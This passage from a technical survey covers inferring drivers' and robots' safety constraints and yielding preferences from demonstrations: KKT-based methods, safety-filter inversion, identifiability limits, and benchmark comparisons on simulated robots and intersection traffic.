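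Zhang and colleagues compared their method with an offline version, ICSDICE, on five simulated walking robots with hidden constraints. Both methods received 50,000 safe transitions, and ICSDICE also received 200,000 that might be unsafe. The table gives the average number of violations per 1,000-step episode for a policy trained with each learned constraint.

| Robot and hidden limit | ICSDICE | Counterfactual KKT | Counterfactual KKT with a learned reward |
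|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, forward speed | 87.5 | 2.8 | 7.1 |
| Ant, joint speeds | 82.3 | 15.3 | 89.4 |
| Hopper, foot-joint angle | 110.6 | 17.6 | 65.1 |
| Half-cheetah, position | 83.0 | 54.3 | 133.5 |
| Walker, forward speed | 170.1 | 74.3 | 138.0 |

With the true reward, the new method had 35% to 97% fewer violations, depending on the task, though the difference on the half-cheetah is small compared with the variation between runs. The claim that it needs no unsafe data applies only to learning the constraint, since both methods used the 200,000 extra transitions to train their final policies.

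The last column is more relevant to human drivers, whose rewards nobody knows. When a network trained on reward values replaced the true reward, violations rose on all five tasks and exceeded those of ICSDICE on two. Training the network to match both the values and the gradients of the true reward brought violations down again, but an analyst of human behaviour does not have those gradients.

Zhang and colleagues tested what the KKT conditions contribute by removing parts of the method one at a time. Without the simulated trajectories, the learned constraint separated safe from unsafe states no better than chance on four of the five tasks. KKT conditions at recorded points cannot determine the shape of a flexible network elsewhere. With only the simulated trajectories, the constraint ranked states well but rejected every transition in the test data.

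A constraint with one unknown number is much easier to infer. For each of four robots, Zhang and colleagues fitted the dynamics to one trajectory and solved a mixed-integer program for a single threshold. The estimates were 64 for a true value of 64, $-2.98$ for $-3$, 0.048 for 0.04, and $-2.05$ for $-3$. Zhang and colleagues link the larger error in the last estimate to demonstrations that satisfied the KKT conditions less well. A margin or a deviation weight is also a single unknown number, so the poor result of KKT conditions with neural networks need not apply to safety preferences.

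The counterfactual argument also assumes that experts take every permitted opportunity. This mostly held in the simulations, where at least 92% of the retained trajectories on each task broke the constraint. But if a distracted driver missed a permitted gap, the method would wrongly mark it as forbidden. The preference for large additive shares has the same weakness.

### Inverting a safety filter by formula

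Nguyen and colleagues go further and solve the KKT conditions of a safety filter for the unknown obstacle by hand. As a one-dimensional example, suppose a robot at position 0 would take a step of 2 without the filter. An obstacle of radius 1 is centred at 3, so the barrier function is $b(s)=(s-3)^2-1$ and $b(0)=8$. With a decay rate of 0.5, the barrier value after the step must be at least 4. The filter therefore returns the longest permitted step towards the obstacle, $3-\sqrt5\approx0.764$.

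An observer who knows the radius and the decay rate, and sees both the intended step of 2 and the actual step of 0.764, can work backwards:

1. The filter shortened the step, so stationarity places the obstacle ahead of the robot, at an unknown distance $t$ from the new position.
2. The constraint was active, so the new barrier value is exactly half the old one: $t^2-1=0.5\,\big[(t+0.764)^2-1\big]$.
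3. This simplifies to $0.5t^2-0.764t-0.792=0$, whose only positive root is $t=2.236$.
4. The obstacle is at $0.764+2.236=3$.

In the plane, the correction to the control is a vector that gives the obstacle's direction, and the same kind of quadratic equation gives its distance. For an obstacle of this form, the equation always has exactly one positive root.

The observer can use the same equation to infer a preference. If the observer knows where the obstacle is but not how much room $r$ the robot keeps around it, the active constraint gives $0.5\,r^2=5-0.5\times9$, so $r=1$. The observer then needs the intended action only to check that the constraint was active.

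With this formula, an error of 0.1 in the observed step moves the inferred obstacle by about 0.3. An error in the intended step can be worse. If the observer took the intended step to be only 0.5, the filter would appear to have pushed the robot forwards, and the formula would place the obstacle at 0.06, with the robot already inside it. Nguyen and colleagues ignore corrections below a threshold, which removes some false alarms but does not correct a systematic error in the intended action.

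If the robots must also keep a formation, the equations contain a second multiplier and leave one degree of freedom. Nguyen and colleagues then use Newton's method to minimise the squared residuals plus a penalty on the distance from an initial guess, which the formula provides. They prove that the method converges to a stationary point of this penalised problem. That point need not be the true obstacle, because the penalty pulls the estimate towards the initial guess.

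### The 100 rollouts

Nguyen and colleagues tested the method on 100 simulated runs in which two robots in formation passed two or three obstacles that at least one robot did not know about. They compared it with a matcher that searched for the obstacle position at which the filter's output best matched the observed action.

| Robots' avoidance rule and inference method | Collisions | False obstacles | Position error | Obstacles discovered |
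|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier condition, KKT inversion | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.001 | 90% |
| Barrier condition, output matching | 0.4 | 7.4 | 1.497 | 80% |
| Plain distance rule, KKT inversion | 5.6 | 0.0 | 0.002 | 19% |
| Plain distance rule, output matching | 6.7 | 0.0 | – | 0% |

The barrier condition affected discovery more than the inference method did. Under the plain distance rule, a robot reacts only when its next step would enter the obstacle, which is often too late to warn its partner. Under the barrier condition, it slows down earlier. People should likewise be easier to learn from if they brake early rather than at the last moment.

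The position errors are weaker evidence about output matching than they seem. The matcher used Nelder-Mead, a derivative-free search, and stopped after 100 iterations to keep up with real time, so the experiment does not test gradient-based matching. Without noise, the true obstacle reproduces the observed action exactly under either method, so the matcher's error of 1.497 comes from the search failing to find it.

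The matcher might have failed even with gradients. In the one-dimensional example, any guess beyond 7 leaves the intended step of 2 unchanged, so the gradient of the matching error is zero there. Nguyen and colleagues found that the matcher converged only from guesses close to the true obstacle, while their Newton method converged from most starting points. A fair comparison would use a differentiable filter with smoothed gradients, or start it from the formula's answer.

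The test also favoured inversion, because the observer knew the intended action exactly and Nguyen and colleagues report no test with measurement noise. They also ran the method on two four-legged robots joined by a rope, and the front robot inferred obstacles in time to avoid them, but it too observed its partner's filtered action directly. Cooperating robots can know each other's intended actions by sharing a planner, whereas someone who records traffic has to guess them.

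### Choosing between the approaches

| Approach | What it needs besides states and actions | Effect of noise | Computation | Dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility with large shares | A barrier and many varied drivers | The most assertive few records decide | No inner problem | Known |
| KKT residuals | The cost, up to a few weights, and records at the boundary | Biased; the safety guarantee is lost | Seconds in the published tests; grows with the data | Known, or learned in advance |
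| Counterfactual KKT | The reward and near-optimal experts | Mistakes look like prohibitions | 5–10 minutes per training run | Learned |
| Closed-form inversion | The desired control and one active constraint | Errors pass straight through | A formula | Known |
| Differentiating the filter | The desired control and many records | Averages out if the model is right | One solve per record and step | Known |

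For large collections of noisy driving data, differentiating through the filter looks like the best choice if the analyst has a credible desired control. This method measures errors in the units of the recorded actions and averages them over all records. A mixed-integer program needs new binary variables for each additional record, which Chou and colleagues list as a shortcoming. Without a credible desired control, additive shares are the safer option, although they describe what drivers permit themselves, not how much they give up for others.

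The KKT conditions can also supply a starting point for gradient descent. With a guess of $\theta_1=3$ for the slope of the margin function, the two-car filter was inactive and the gradient was zero. Stationarity at the recorded speeds gives a positive multiplier for any guess of $\theta_1$. Complementary slackness then requires the recorded closing speed of 0.75 to equal the limit of $0.75\,\theta_1$, so $\theta_1=1$.

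## When the data can determine the preference

In the example of the two approaching cars, car 1 stops. Its driver may have given way, or may never have wanted to go fast. Cosner and colleagues ask this question more generally, whether an agent acted as it did because it wanted to or because it had to. Noise is a milder problem because random errors average out over many records. But if two values of a parameter predict the same actions in every recorded situation, the analyst cannot tell which is right by collecting more records of similar situations. The parameter is then not identifiable, and the analyst needs a different kind of record or an extra assumption.

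### What an encounter reveals

Suppose the analyst knows that the desired controls are $1$ and $-1$, but knows neither the weight $w_1$ nor the limit $L$ on the closing speed. The recorded speeds are $0$ and $-0.75$, so the drivers gave up $d_1=1$ and $d_2=0.25$. If the constraint is active,

$$d_1+d_2=2-L,\qquad \frac{d_2}{d_1+d_2}=w_1 .$$

The total concession gives $L=0.75$, and its division gives $w_1=0.2$. Two observed speeds determine two unknowns.

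The limit still mixes two habits, the minimum distance $m$ that the drivers keep and the slope $\theta_1$ of their margin function. At a gap of $g$ between the cars it is

$$L=\theta_1\,\frac{g^2-m^2}{2g}.$$

At a gap of 2, every pair $(\theta_1, m)$ with $\theta_1(4-m^2)=3$ gives the same limit of 0.75. A second record at a gap of 3, where the cars close at 1.33, adds the equation $\theta_1(9-m^2)=8$. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives $5\theta_1=5$, so $\theta_1=1$ and $m=1$.

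The two gaps have to differ substantially. If the analyst measures the second closing speed as 1.23 instead of 1.33, the estimates become $\theta_1=0.88$ and $m=0.77$, which is inaccurate but usable. With a second gap of 2.2 instead of 3, the same error of 0.1 leaves no minimum distance that satisfies both equations.

A record with an inactive constraint gives only a bound. For example, if the cars close at their desired rate of 0.6 when the gap is 2, and the analyst knows that $m=1$, the slope must be at least 0.8.

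### An unknown desired control

Now suppose the analyst knows car 2's desired control but has to guess car 1's. If the guess is $a$, car 1 gave up $a$ and the inferred weight is

$$w_1=\frac{0.25}{a+0.25}.$$

The true desired control, $a=1$, gives a weight of 0.2. A guess of $a=0.25$ gives a weight of 0.5, and a filter with these two values reproduces the recorded speeds of $0$ and $-0.75$ exactly, but it makes an obliging driver appear to have split the effort evenly. A guess of $a=0$ gives a weight of 1, which describes a driver who never yields.

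The derivatives of the filter's output show where the ambiguity lies. While the constraint is active, the predicted controls are $u_1=w_1a+(1-w_1)(c+L)$ and $u_2=u_1-L$, where $c$ is car 2's desired control. At the true values, they change with each parameter at these rates:

| Parameter | Effect on $u_1$ | Effect on $u_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of car 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Desired control of car 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
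| Desired control of car 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Limit on the closing speed | 0.8 | −0.2 |

Changing the weight or either desired control shifts both cars' speeds by the same amount. Raising the weight by 0.1 has the same effect as raising car 1's desired speed by 0.625, so the two changes cannot be distinguished from a single record. Changing the limit affects the speeds in a different pattern, so a wrong desired control makes the estimated weight wrong but not the estimated limit, provided the constraint was active.

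Implicit differentiation already computes these rates, so an analyst can stack them for all records and check them before trusting a fit. If some combination of parameter changes leaves every prediction unchanged, the data do not determine those parameters separately. The check is local, so it can miss a very different set of parameters that fits equally well.

Varied encounters can resolve the ambiguity. At a gap of 3, the true parameters give speeds of 0.47 and −0.87. Between the two gaps, the closing speed rises by 0.58 and car 1's speed by 0.47, so car 1 accounts for 80% of the increase. That share equals $1-w_1$, so the analyst can find the weight without knowing either desired control. The wrong hypothesis, a desired speed of 0.25 and a weight of 0.5, does not fit the new record. Under it, the desired closing speed is only 1.25, below the limit of 1.33, so the predicted speeds are 0.25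 and −1.

Records of the same drivers on an empty road help too, because they show the desired controls directly. They determine the weight when combined with a record of a conflict.

Both remedies make the strong assumption that the desired control is the same across situations, or changes in a way the analyst knows. In the lane swaps of Remy and colleagues, for example, the handcrafted desired control changes as the road runs out. But if the desired control can change freely, the analyst can set it equal to the recorded action in every record. The filter then has nothing to correct, and any weight fits the data perfectly.

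Remy and colleagues propose to learn desired controls from data in future work. Training one flexible network for the desired control and another for the weights on the same encounters would risk this failure. It would be safer to learn the desired control from drivers with nobody near them and then keep it fixed, although people may want different things in traffic than on an empty road.

An analyst can also put a prior on the desired control, which means judging which values are plausible before seeing the encounter. If car 1's desired speed is probably between 0.8 and 1.2, its weight is probably between 0.17 and 0.24, which may be precise enough. But repeating the same encounter a thousand times would not narrow the range for the weight.

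### A cost that imitates a constraint

A driver who stays at 25 metres per second may be obeying a limit or may dislike speed. In *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that this ambiguity is general. They consider an agent that maximises a reward $r$ while keeping certain safety costs $\Psi$ within a budget. Under their assumptions, which include strict convexity, the agent behaves exactly like one without constraints whose reward is

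$$r-\Psi\xi^\star ,$$

where $\xi^\star$ contains the multipliers of the constraints. Each constraint becomes a price.

For the driver who would like to travel at 30 but must not exceed 25, the limit's Lagrange multiplier was 5. A driver with no limit but a penalty of 5 per unit of speed minimises $\tfrac12(u-30)^2+5u$ and also travels at 25. If the limit rises to 28, the constrained driver speeds up to 28 and the other stays at 25. If the limit stays at 25 but both drivers would like to travel at 35, the constrained driver stays at 25 and the other speeds up to 30. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore warn that a reward which absorbs the constraint may not carry over to different dynamics or safety constraints.

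Varied tasks are again the remedy, and it is particularly useful to vary how much of a hurry the drivers are in. If many drivers keep to the same speed however late they are, that speed is probably a limit. The analyst still has to restrict which cost functions the drivers might have. Chou and colleagues prove that uncertainty about the cost can only reduce what can be learned about a constraint from demonstrations, because it enlarges the set of explanations that fit the data.

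Assuming more about the agent has the opposite effect. Chou and colleagues also show that an analyst who assumes the demonstrations are globally optimal can learn at least as many unsafe states as one who assumes they are only locally optimal. However, the analyst who assumes global optimality may treat a route as forbidden when the demonstrator simply overlooked it.

Cosner and colleagues settle the matter by convention. They prefer large shares, which means attributing as much of a driver's restraint to the constraint as the recorded actions allow, so the default answer to their question is that the driver "had to" hold back.

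### A theorem on local identifiability

For a robot with a safety filter, Nguyen and colleagues give conditions under which a single observation is enough. The observer sees the robot's state, its intended action and its filtered action, and wants to infer $k$ unknown numbers $\theta$ in the barrier function $b(s,\theta)$. Here $s$ is the part of the state that the barrier depends on, such as position, and the matrix $B$ describes how the control moves $s$ in one time step. The parameters are locally identifiable, meaning that no other values nearby explain the observation, if three conditions hold:

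1. The constraint is active and has a positive multiplier $\lambda$.
2. The matrix $B$ has rank at least $k$.
3. The matrix of mixed derivatives $\partial^2b/\partial s\,\partial\theta$ has rank at least $k$.

The proof counts equations. For a robot with $m$ controls, stationarity gives $m$ of them,

$$u^\star-u^{\text{des}}=\lambda\,B^\top\nabla_s b(s_{t+1},\theta),$$

and the active constraint gives one more. The unknowns are $\theta$ and $\lambda$, so there are $k+1$. The rank conditions make $\theta$ a function of $\lambda$ near the solution, and the active constraint then fixes $\lambda$.

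When no constraint is active, the filter changes nothing and stationarity reduces to $0=0$. The rank of $B$ is the number of independent directions the robot can move in. An obstacle's centre in the plane has two coordinates, so a robot that can only move along a rail does not satisfy the condition.

For example, the earlier robot intended a step of 2 but took one of 0.764. An obstacle of radius 1 centred on the rail at 3 explains the step, but so does one of the same size centred at 2.91 along the rail and half a unit to the side.

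The mixed-derivative condition requires that changing the parameter change the direction or strength of the barrier's push. Moving the centre of a quadratic barrier always does this, because the mixed derivative is $-2Q$ and $Q$ is invertible. For such barriers, Nguyen and colleagues prove the stronger result that the recovered centre is the only one possible anywhere, as long as the robot can move in every direction.

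The proof for general barriers has a gap. It relies on the claim that the product of two matrices of rank at least $k$ also has rank at least $k$. This is true when $s$ has exactly $k$ dimensions, as in the obstacle examples, but can fail when $s$ has more. The active constraint must also change along the curve of remaining candidates, which the three conditions do not guarantee. The quadratic case has neither problem.

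The conditions are also stricter than necessary, which matters for preferences. The push of a quadratic barrier is proportional to $Q(s-c)$, which does not contain the radius $r$, so the condition on mixed derivatives fails for the radius. An observer who knows the obstacle's centre can still calculate the radius from the active constraint alone. The decay rate also appears only in that constraint, so one observation can determine either the radius, which sets how much room the robot keeps, or the decay rate, which sets how fast it may approach, but not both.

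### A wrong decay rate

An error in the assumed decay rate moves the inferred obstacle. In the example, the true rate is 0.5 and the obstacle is centred at 3. An observer who assumes a rate of 0.4 requires the new barrier value to be 0.6 times the old one, so the distance $t$ from the robot's new position to the centre satisfies

$$t^2-1=0.6\,\big[(t+0.764)^2-1\big].$$

The positive solution is $t=2.93$, so the centre is at about 3.70. If we assume a rate of 0.6, the centre is at 2.56. Both answers reproduce the observed step of 0.764 exactly.

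Placing the obstacle too far away is more dangerous than placing it too close. The real obstacle extends from 2 to 4. An observer who places its centre at 3.70 believes that everything up to 2.70 is free and may drive into the obstacle, while one who places its centre at 2.56 only loses some usable space on the near side.

A second step provides another equation. If the robot again intends a step of 2, the true filter lets it advance by 0.504, while the filter with a rate of 0.4 and an obstacle at 3.70 predicts 0.574. This difference could in principle distinguish the two explanations, but an error of 0.1 in the measured position would hide it. Nguyen and colleagues avoid the issue by having every robot use the same filter, with a decay rate and radius that all of them know. A traffic analyst doesn't know these values for human drivers, and so needs measurements from several moments in each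 approach, at clearly different distances, and has to assume that the driver's caution stays the same throughout.

### Several active constraints

An action that several constraints shape at once is harder to interpret. Nguyen and colleagues consider a robot in the plane that avoids an unknown obstacle while keeping formation with a partner. Stationarity becomes

$$u^\star-u^{\text{des}}=\lambda\,\nabla_u b+\nu\,\nabla_u g_{\text{form}},$$

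where $g_{\text{form}}$ is the formation constraint and $\nu$ its multiplier. This gives two equations, and the active obstacle constraint gives a third. The unknowns are the obstacle's two coordinates, $\lambda$ and $\nu$, so one degree of freedom remains. The formation constraint is active too, but it contains only positions that the observer already knows. It adds an unknown multiplier without adding an equation that would help to find it.

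Suppose the robot is heading along the first axis, the filter changes its control by $(-1,-0.5)$, and the formation pulls it in the direction $(0,-1)$. The part of the change due to the obstacle is $(-1,-0.5+\nu)$. The obstacle is ahead and to the left if $\nu=0$, straight ahead if $\nu=0.5$, and ahead and to the right if $\nu=1$. For each direction, the active constraint gives a matching distance to the obstacle.

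Nguyen and colleagues use a Newton method whose initial guess acts as a prior that selects one of these candidates. They also skip the inference if the formation alone explains the correction. A second observation with the partner in a different direction would add information if the obstacle has not moved.

Deviation weights have the same problem. In the earlier example with three cars, car 3 follows car 1 while cars 1 and 2 approach each other, and both constraints are active. The cars give up 0.967, 0.283 and 0.167. Eliminating the two multipliers from the stationarity conditions leaves one equation for the weights:

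$$0.967\,w_1=0.283\,w_2-0.167\,w_3 .$$

Since the weights sum to one, there are two equations for three unknowns. The true proportions of 1 : 4 : 1 satisfy them, but so do 1 : 6.35 : 5, and both predict the recorded speeds exactly, so car 3's weight could be 0.17 or 0.40. When each agent has a single control, every active constraint beyond the first leaves one more degree of freedom.

Crowded scenes therefore contain more interactions but may determine each driver's weight less well. Adding an encounter between only cars 1 and 2 fixes the ratio of their weights at 4, which then determines all three cars' weights. Such a record may not exist for drivers who met only once, and a driver's weight may be different in a crowd.

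Normalisation does not help here, because it fixes only the overall scale of the weights.

### Caution and physical limits

A lorry driver who brakes early may be cautious or may just need the distance. At 20 metres per second, a car that can brake at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop, and a lorry that can brake at only 4 needs 50. In a recording of safe driving, the lorry is therefore always at least 50 metres from a wall at that speed, whatever its driver's preferences.

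*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) examines what this means for methods that infer constraints from safe demonstrations. It distinguishes the failure set, the states where a collision has already happened, from the backward reachable tube, all states from which a collision is unavoidable. The tube depends on how well the vehicle can brake and steer and on the disturbances it may meet.

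They prove that an agent that avoids the failure set has the same optimal policies as one that avoids the tube. An agent that entered the tube would inevitably reach the failure set, so avoiding failure requires staying out of the tube. The tube also includes the failure set, so staying out of the tube avoids failure. Therefore, no set of safe demonstrations can reveal which constraint the agent was following.

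They then prove that an idealised learning algorithm returns the tube. The algorithm trains a classifier to separate the states that an unconstrained learner visits from those that the expert visits. If the expert behaves with enough randomness to reach every state outside the tube, the classifier marks exactly the tube as forbidden. Real drivers leave much of the safe space unvisited, and the proof does not apply to those states. Combining many tasks helps because together they cover more of the space.

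In a test, simulated vehicles drove around a disc of radius 1. An agile vehicle could adjust its speed and turning rate by up to 1.5, and a sluggish one by up to 0.7. The algorithm received about 200 demonstrations of varied trips. The learned regions resembled the tubes computed from the known obstacle, and the sluggish vehicle's region was larger. Qadri and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to the demonstrations' limited coverage. For a very agile vehicle, the tube hardly differs from the obstacle, which may be why earlier researchers who worked with agile systems did not notice the difference.

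A constraint learned from lorries makes a car needlessly cautious. One learned from very agile vehicles transfers better, because a lorry's planner can use it to work out the lorry's stopping distance. Qadri and colleagues suggest learning a constraint for each of several kinds of vehicle and keeping only the states that all the constraints forbid.

This remedy assumes that all the drivers avoid the same thing, which is a drawback when learning preferences. If the car's driver is also more daring than the lorry's, the common region reflects the daring driver's margin. When the analyst knows the vehicles, it is more direct to add their braking limits to the filter as control constraints. A margin fitted on top of those limits is then more likely to reflect the driver's preference.

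### When different environments are enough

For rewards, theorists have worked out how much variety is necessary. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study agents whose objective includes a bonus for keeping their choices random. Such an agent prefers better actions but occasionally takes every other one too, so its choice probabilities reveal how much better one action is than another. Even complete knowledge of these probabilities in one environment does not determine the reward. For any function $\Phi$ of the state, the reward

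$$\tilde r(x,u)=r(x,u)+\delta\,\mathbb E\big[\Phi(x')\mid x,u\big]-\Phi(x)$$

leads to the same behaviour as $r$, where $x'$ is the next state and $\delta$ is the discount factor, which sets how much less the future counts than the present.

For example, suppose a driver has a fixed destination, there is no discounting, and $\Phi$ grows with the distance covered. The extra terms reward the driver for pressing the accelerator, by exactly the progress this produces on a dry road. These rewards add up to the same total over the whole trip however the driver gets there, so they change no decisions. On ice, pressing the accelerator produces less progress but brings the same extra reward, so a driver with the altered reward would accelerate more than one with the original.

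Cao, Cohen and Szpruch prove that observing behaviour under the same reward in two sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors, determines the reward up to a constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that the reward remains ambiguous if adding suitable $\Phi$ terms to it in each environment can produce the same altered reward in both. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) treats the two environments as having separate experts with the same reward.

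These theorems support using varied encounters, but they do not apply directly to a safety filter, which predicts a single action and has no random bonus. They also assume that the reward is the same in every environment. If the data come from different experts, this means assuming that those experts have identical preferences, whereas a study of safety preferences usually aims to measure how people differ.

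### Agents that are not optimal

So far, the agent has always solved its optimisation correctly. Now suppose that car 1's driver habitually brakes 0.2 more than intended, so that the recorded speeds are $-0.2$ and $-0.75$. The filter fits these speeds perfectly with a weight of 0.17 and a margin slope of 0.73, although the driver's true values are 0.2 and 1. Because a consistent mistake does not average out, the fitted values describe a more obliging driver and a more cautious pair than the true values do.

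*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, the procedure that turns the reward into behaviour, including any biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy $\pi=p(R)$. Every policy is compatible with every reward, since a planner may produce $\pi$ whatever the reward is. Without an assumption about the planner, behaviour therefore puts no restriction on the reward.

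It is natural to reply that absurd explanations are more complicated than sensible ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that they are not, if complexity means the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Applied to a driver who brakes for another car, their three simplest explanations are:

- The driver wants nothing and follows a fixed rule.
- The driver enjoys each action at the moment of taking it and always chooses the most enjoyable one.
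- The driver dislikes each action taken and always chooses the worst one.

All three require little more than a description of the policy itself, whereas a realistic account of human aims and biases requires more. Reversing both the reward and the planner also leaves the behaviour and the complexity almost unchanged. For example, a driver who wants to be safe and succeeds is about as simple to describe as one who wants to crash and consistently fails. This part of the argument is only semi-formal, because program length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is shortest.

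Observing the person in more environments does not help when the observer does not know how the person plans, whereas Cao, Cohen and Szpruch assume the observer has this knowledge. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about the reward or the planner that behaviour alone cannot establish. They note that people often agree about when someone is acting irrationally, so people must already share such assumptions.

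The safety filter is an assumption of this kind, because it fixes the planner and leaves only a few numbers to estimate. The assumption matters little for predicting what drivers will do in familiar situations, where all explanations of the same policy make the same predictions. It matters more when someone uses a fitted weight to decide who was to blame for a crash, or when a robot tries to give a person what they want. Asking drivers after a trial how fast they wanted to go and whether they meant to yield would provide evidence from outside the recording, but they may not know, or may prefer to seem considerate.

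### Choosing informative encounters

An experimenter who can set up the encounters can choose informative ones. In the two-car example with known desired controls, changing the weight by a small amount changes each predicted speed by the total concession times that amount. The total concession is 0.67 at a gap of 3, 1.25 at a gap of 2 and 1.58 at a gap of 1.5. The information in a record grows with the square of the total concession, so with equal noise, one record at a gap of 1.5 contains nearly as much information as six at a gap of 3. The most informative encounters are also the most dangerous, which is a good reason to stage them in a simulator.

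Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025), in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, automate the choice for robots that have to avoid an unknown region. The method represents the constraint by a Gaussian process, a model that gives an estimate and an uncertainty at every point. Each round has four steps:

1. Use the KKT conditions to find the points where existing demonstrations touch the constraint and the direction of the boundary there, and fit the Gaussian process to them.
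2. Draw several plausible constraints from the fitted model, and find the point on each one's boundary where the model is most uncertain.
3. Choose a start and a goal such that the shortest safe path between them should press against the boundary at that point.
4. Ask for demonstrations between these starts and goals, and add them to the data.

If the forbidden region bulges outwards at the chosen point, the method places the start and goal on either side of the bulge, so that the path has to bend around it. It also tries a second placement, at right angles to the first, because the learner does not know the shape in advance and the boundary may curve inwards instead.

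Qiu and colleagues compared this with choosing starts and goals at random. The table shows the percentage of sampled points that each method wrongly classified as safe or unsafe.

| Simulated robot and constraint | Chosen starts and goals | Random starts and goals |
|---|---|---|
| Unicycle, first constraint | 0.04 | 2.12 |
| Unicycle, second constraint | 0.00 | 0.88 |
| Unicycle, third constraint | 0.44 | 5.08 |
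| Quadcopter, hourglass shape | 0.81 | 5.77 |

Both methods were right about most points, and the improvement was largest near the boundary, where it matters for planning. The chosen demonstrations also did better in tests on a robot arm, although Qiu and colleagues give no error rates for those tests because the space of arm positions has seven dimensions.

The demonstrations minimised a smoothness cost that the learner knew, so the experiments show that good questions reduce uncertainty about a constraint when the demonstrator's objective is already known. If the cost is unknown too, the experimenter would also have to vary how much of a hurry the demonstrator is in, for example by rewarding early arrival. However, paying people to hurry could change how they treat one another, and drivers in a simulator risk nothing by cutting in.

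An automated car could create informative encounters on a real road by edging towards nearby vehicles, but it would be experimenting on people without their consent. An analyst can instead select close encounters from existing recordings. The selection should depend on the initial gap and speeds, not on how hard anyone braked, because selecting by braking would over-represent drivers who yield.

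## Testing learned models on held-out data

Well-chosen encounters make a preference easier to infer, but the analyst still cannot check the estimate directly, because recordings do not contain a driver's true deviation weight or margin. The analyst can only test the estimate's consequences, such as the actions it predicts in encounters not used for fitting. A good score supports the whole model, including the barrier function and the desired control, rather than the preference estimate in particular.

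Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish imitating someone from learning what that person wants. Accurate forecasts on held-out data are enough for imitation, but learning what the person wants requires the learned weight to be right.

### What each measure can detect

Displacement error is the distance between the predicted and recorded positions, averaged over the forecast. It measures typical accuracy, so many easy records can hide a few bad forecasts. The miss rate is the percentage of forecasts whose largest error exceeds a threshold, such as one metre. It captures serious failures but not errors below the threshold.

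Likelihood scores a predicted distribution by the probability density it gives to the recorded action. For the earlier mixture of approaching cars, a single weight of 0.5 scores best on squared error. But with a noise variance of 0.1, a distribution with peaks at 0.2 and 0.8 gives a typical recorded pair about twice the density that the single weight does, so likelihood can be used to detect that drivers fall into groups.

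The usual measure for a learned constraint is its violation rate, the percentage of unseen recorded actions that it forbids. A high rate shows that the constraint is too strict, at least in places. A low rate is weaker evidence that the constraint is right, since a constraint that forbids nothing has a rate of zero. Likelihood is also useful here, because tightening a constraint raises the likelihood as long as the constraint still permits what people do.

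All these measures can be computed on forecasts that each start from a recorded state. In a closed-loop simulation, the model's own actions produce the next state, and the other agents may react to them. Such a simulation can reveal errors that build up over time, cars that never start moving, and collisions. Its results also depend on how realistically the other agents behave.

A simulated agent can also be a poor model of people because it performs too well. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) compares 200 simulated episodes per participant with that participant's own behaviour in a pedestrian task. The 52 participants succeeded in 52% of the held-out episodes, while the models with learned rewards succeeded 8 to 27 percentage points more often.

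### The intersection test

In 2026, Remy and colleagues tested their variational model, which predicts a distribution over weights, on the INTERACTION dataset of traffic filmed by drones. They took about 30,000 records from five minutes of traffic at one intersection and split them 80/20 into training and test data. For the desired control, they assumed that every driver wants to reach 10 metres per second, the highest speed in the scene.

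For each test record, the model predicts the weights for up to six cars, the filter turns them into accelerations, and these give the next state. Repeating these steps produces a one-second forecast, which counts as a miss if it is more than one metre off at any point. Remy and colleagues compared five restrictions on the weights with two baselines. One baseline follows the desired control, and the other is a network of the same design that predicts the controls directly, without a filter.

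| Method | Average displacement error (m) | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prediction of the controls | 0.140 | 1.27% |
| Desired control alone | 0.406 | 49.3% |
| Filter, weights unrestricted | 0.221 | 9.31% |
| Filter, weights from a softmax | 0.178 | 10.1% |
| Filter, weights of at least 0 | 0.185 | 9.80% |
| Filter, weights of at least $-\beta_1$ | 0.216 | 8.74% |
| Filter, weights between −1 and 1 | 0.209 | 8.83% |

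All five versions of the filter beat the desired control by a wide margin, but that baseline is weak because it speeds every car up towards 10 metres per second, while most cars in the recording travelled at a constant speed.

The two versions with the lowest displacement errors had learned nothing about who yields. The softmax version gave all cars the same weight in every situation, and the version with non-negative weights gave every car a weight of zero. Zero weights leave only the penalties on control size and slack, so the filter predicts that every car keeps its speed unless a collision-avoidance barrier constraint is active. The three versions with informative weights all had higher displacement errors than the zero-weight version, although their miss rates were up to about one percentage point lower.

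The two measures can disagree because only a large error in predicted acceleration produces a miss. If the acceleration is wrong by a constant $e$ metres per second squared, the position is off by $e/2$ metres after one second and by about $0.19e$ metres on average over ten steps. A miss therefore requires an acceleration error of more than 2 metres per second squared, while the softmax version's displacement error corresponds to a typical error of only 0.9. Equal weights did well on the many uneventful records and worse on the few in which somebody braked or accelerated hard. Those few records contain most of the evidence about yielding.

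The scoring of the forecasts may also have favoured uniform weights. The model draws 32 samples, and Remy and colleagues do not explain how they combined these into one displacement error. If they averaged the samples' errors, any spread in the predicted weights would tend to raise the error, even when the spread was justified.

It is also unclear whether the informative weights measure yielding. Even with no other car nearby, a car that brakes for a stop line departs from a desired control that would accelerate it. A slightly negative weight reverses the effective desired control and so can correct this error, which may explain part of the lower miss rates. Two of the versions also allow weights below $-\beta_1$, for which the filter's objective is not convex.

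The same doubt applies to the example Remy and colleagues discuss in detail. A red car waits for a blue one to cross while a green car arrives. The blue car's weight stays high, the red car's rises towards 1, and the green car's becomes increasingly negative. They interpret this as the last arrival taking the most responsibility. But the green car is also slowing for the intersection. Comparing its weight with those of cars that arrive at an empty intersection would show how much of the effect is due to the other two cars.

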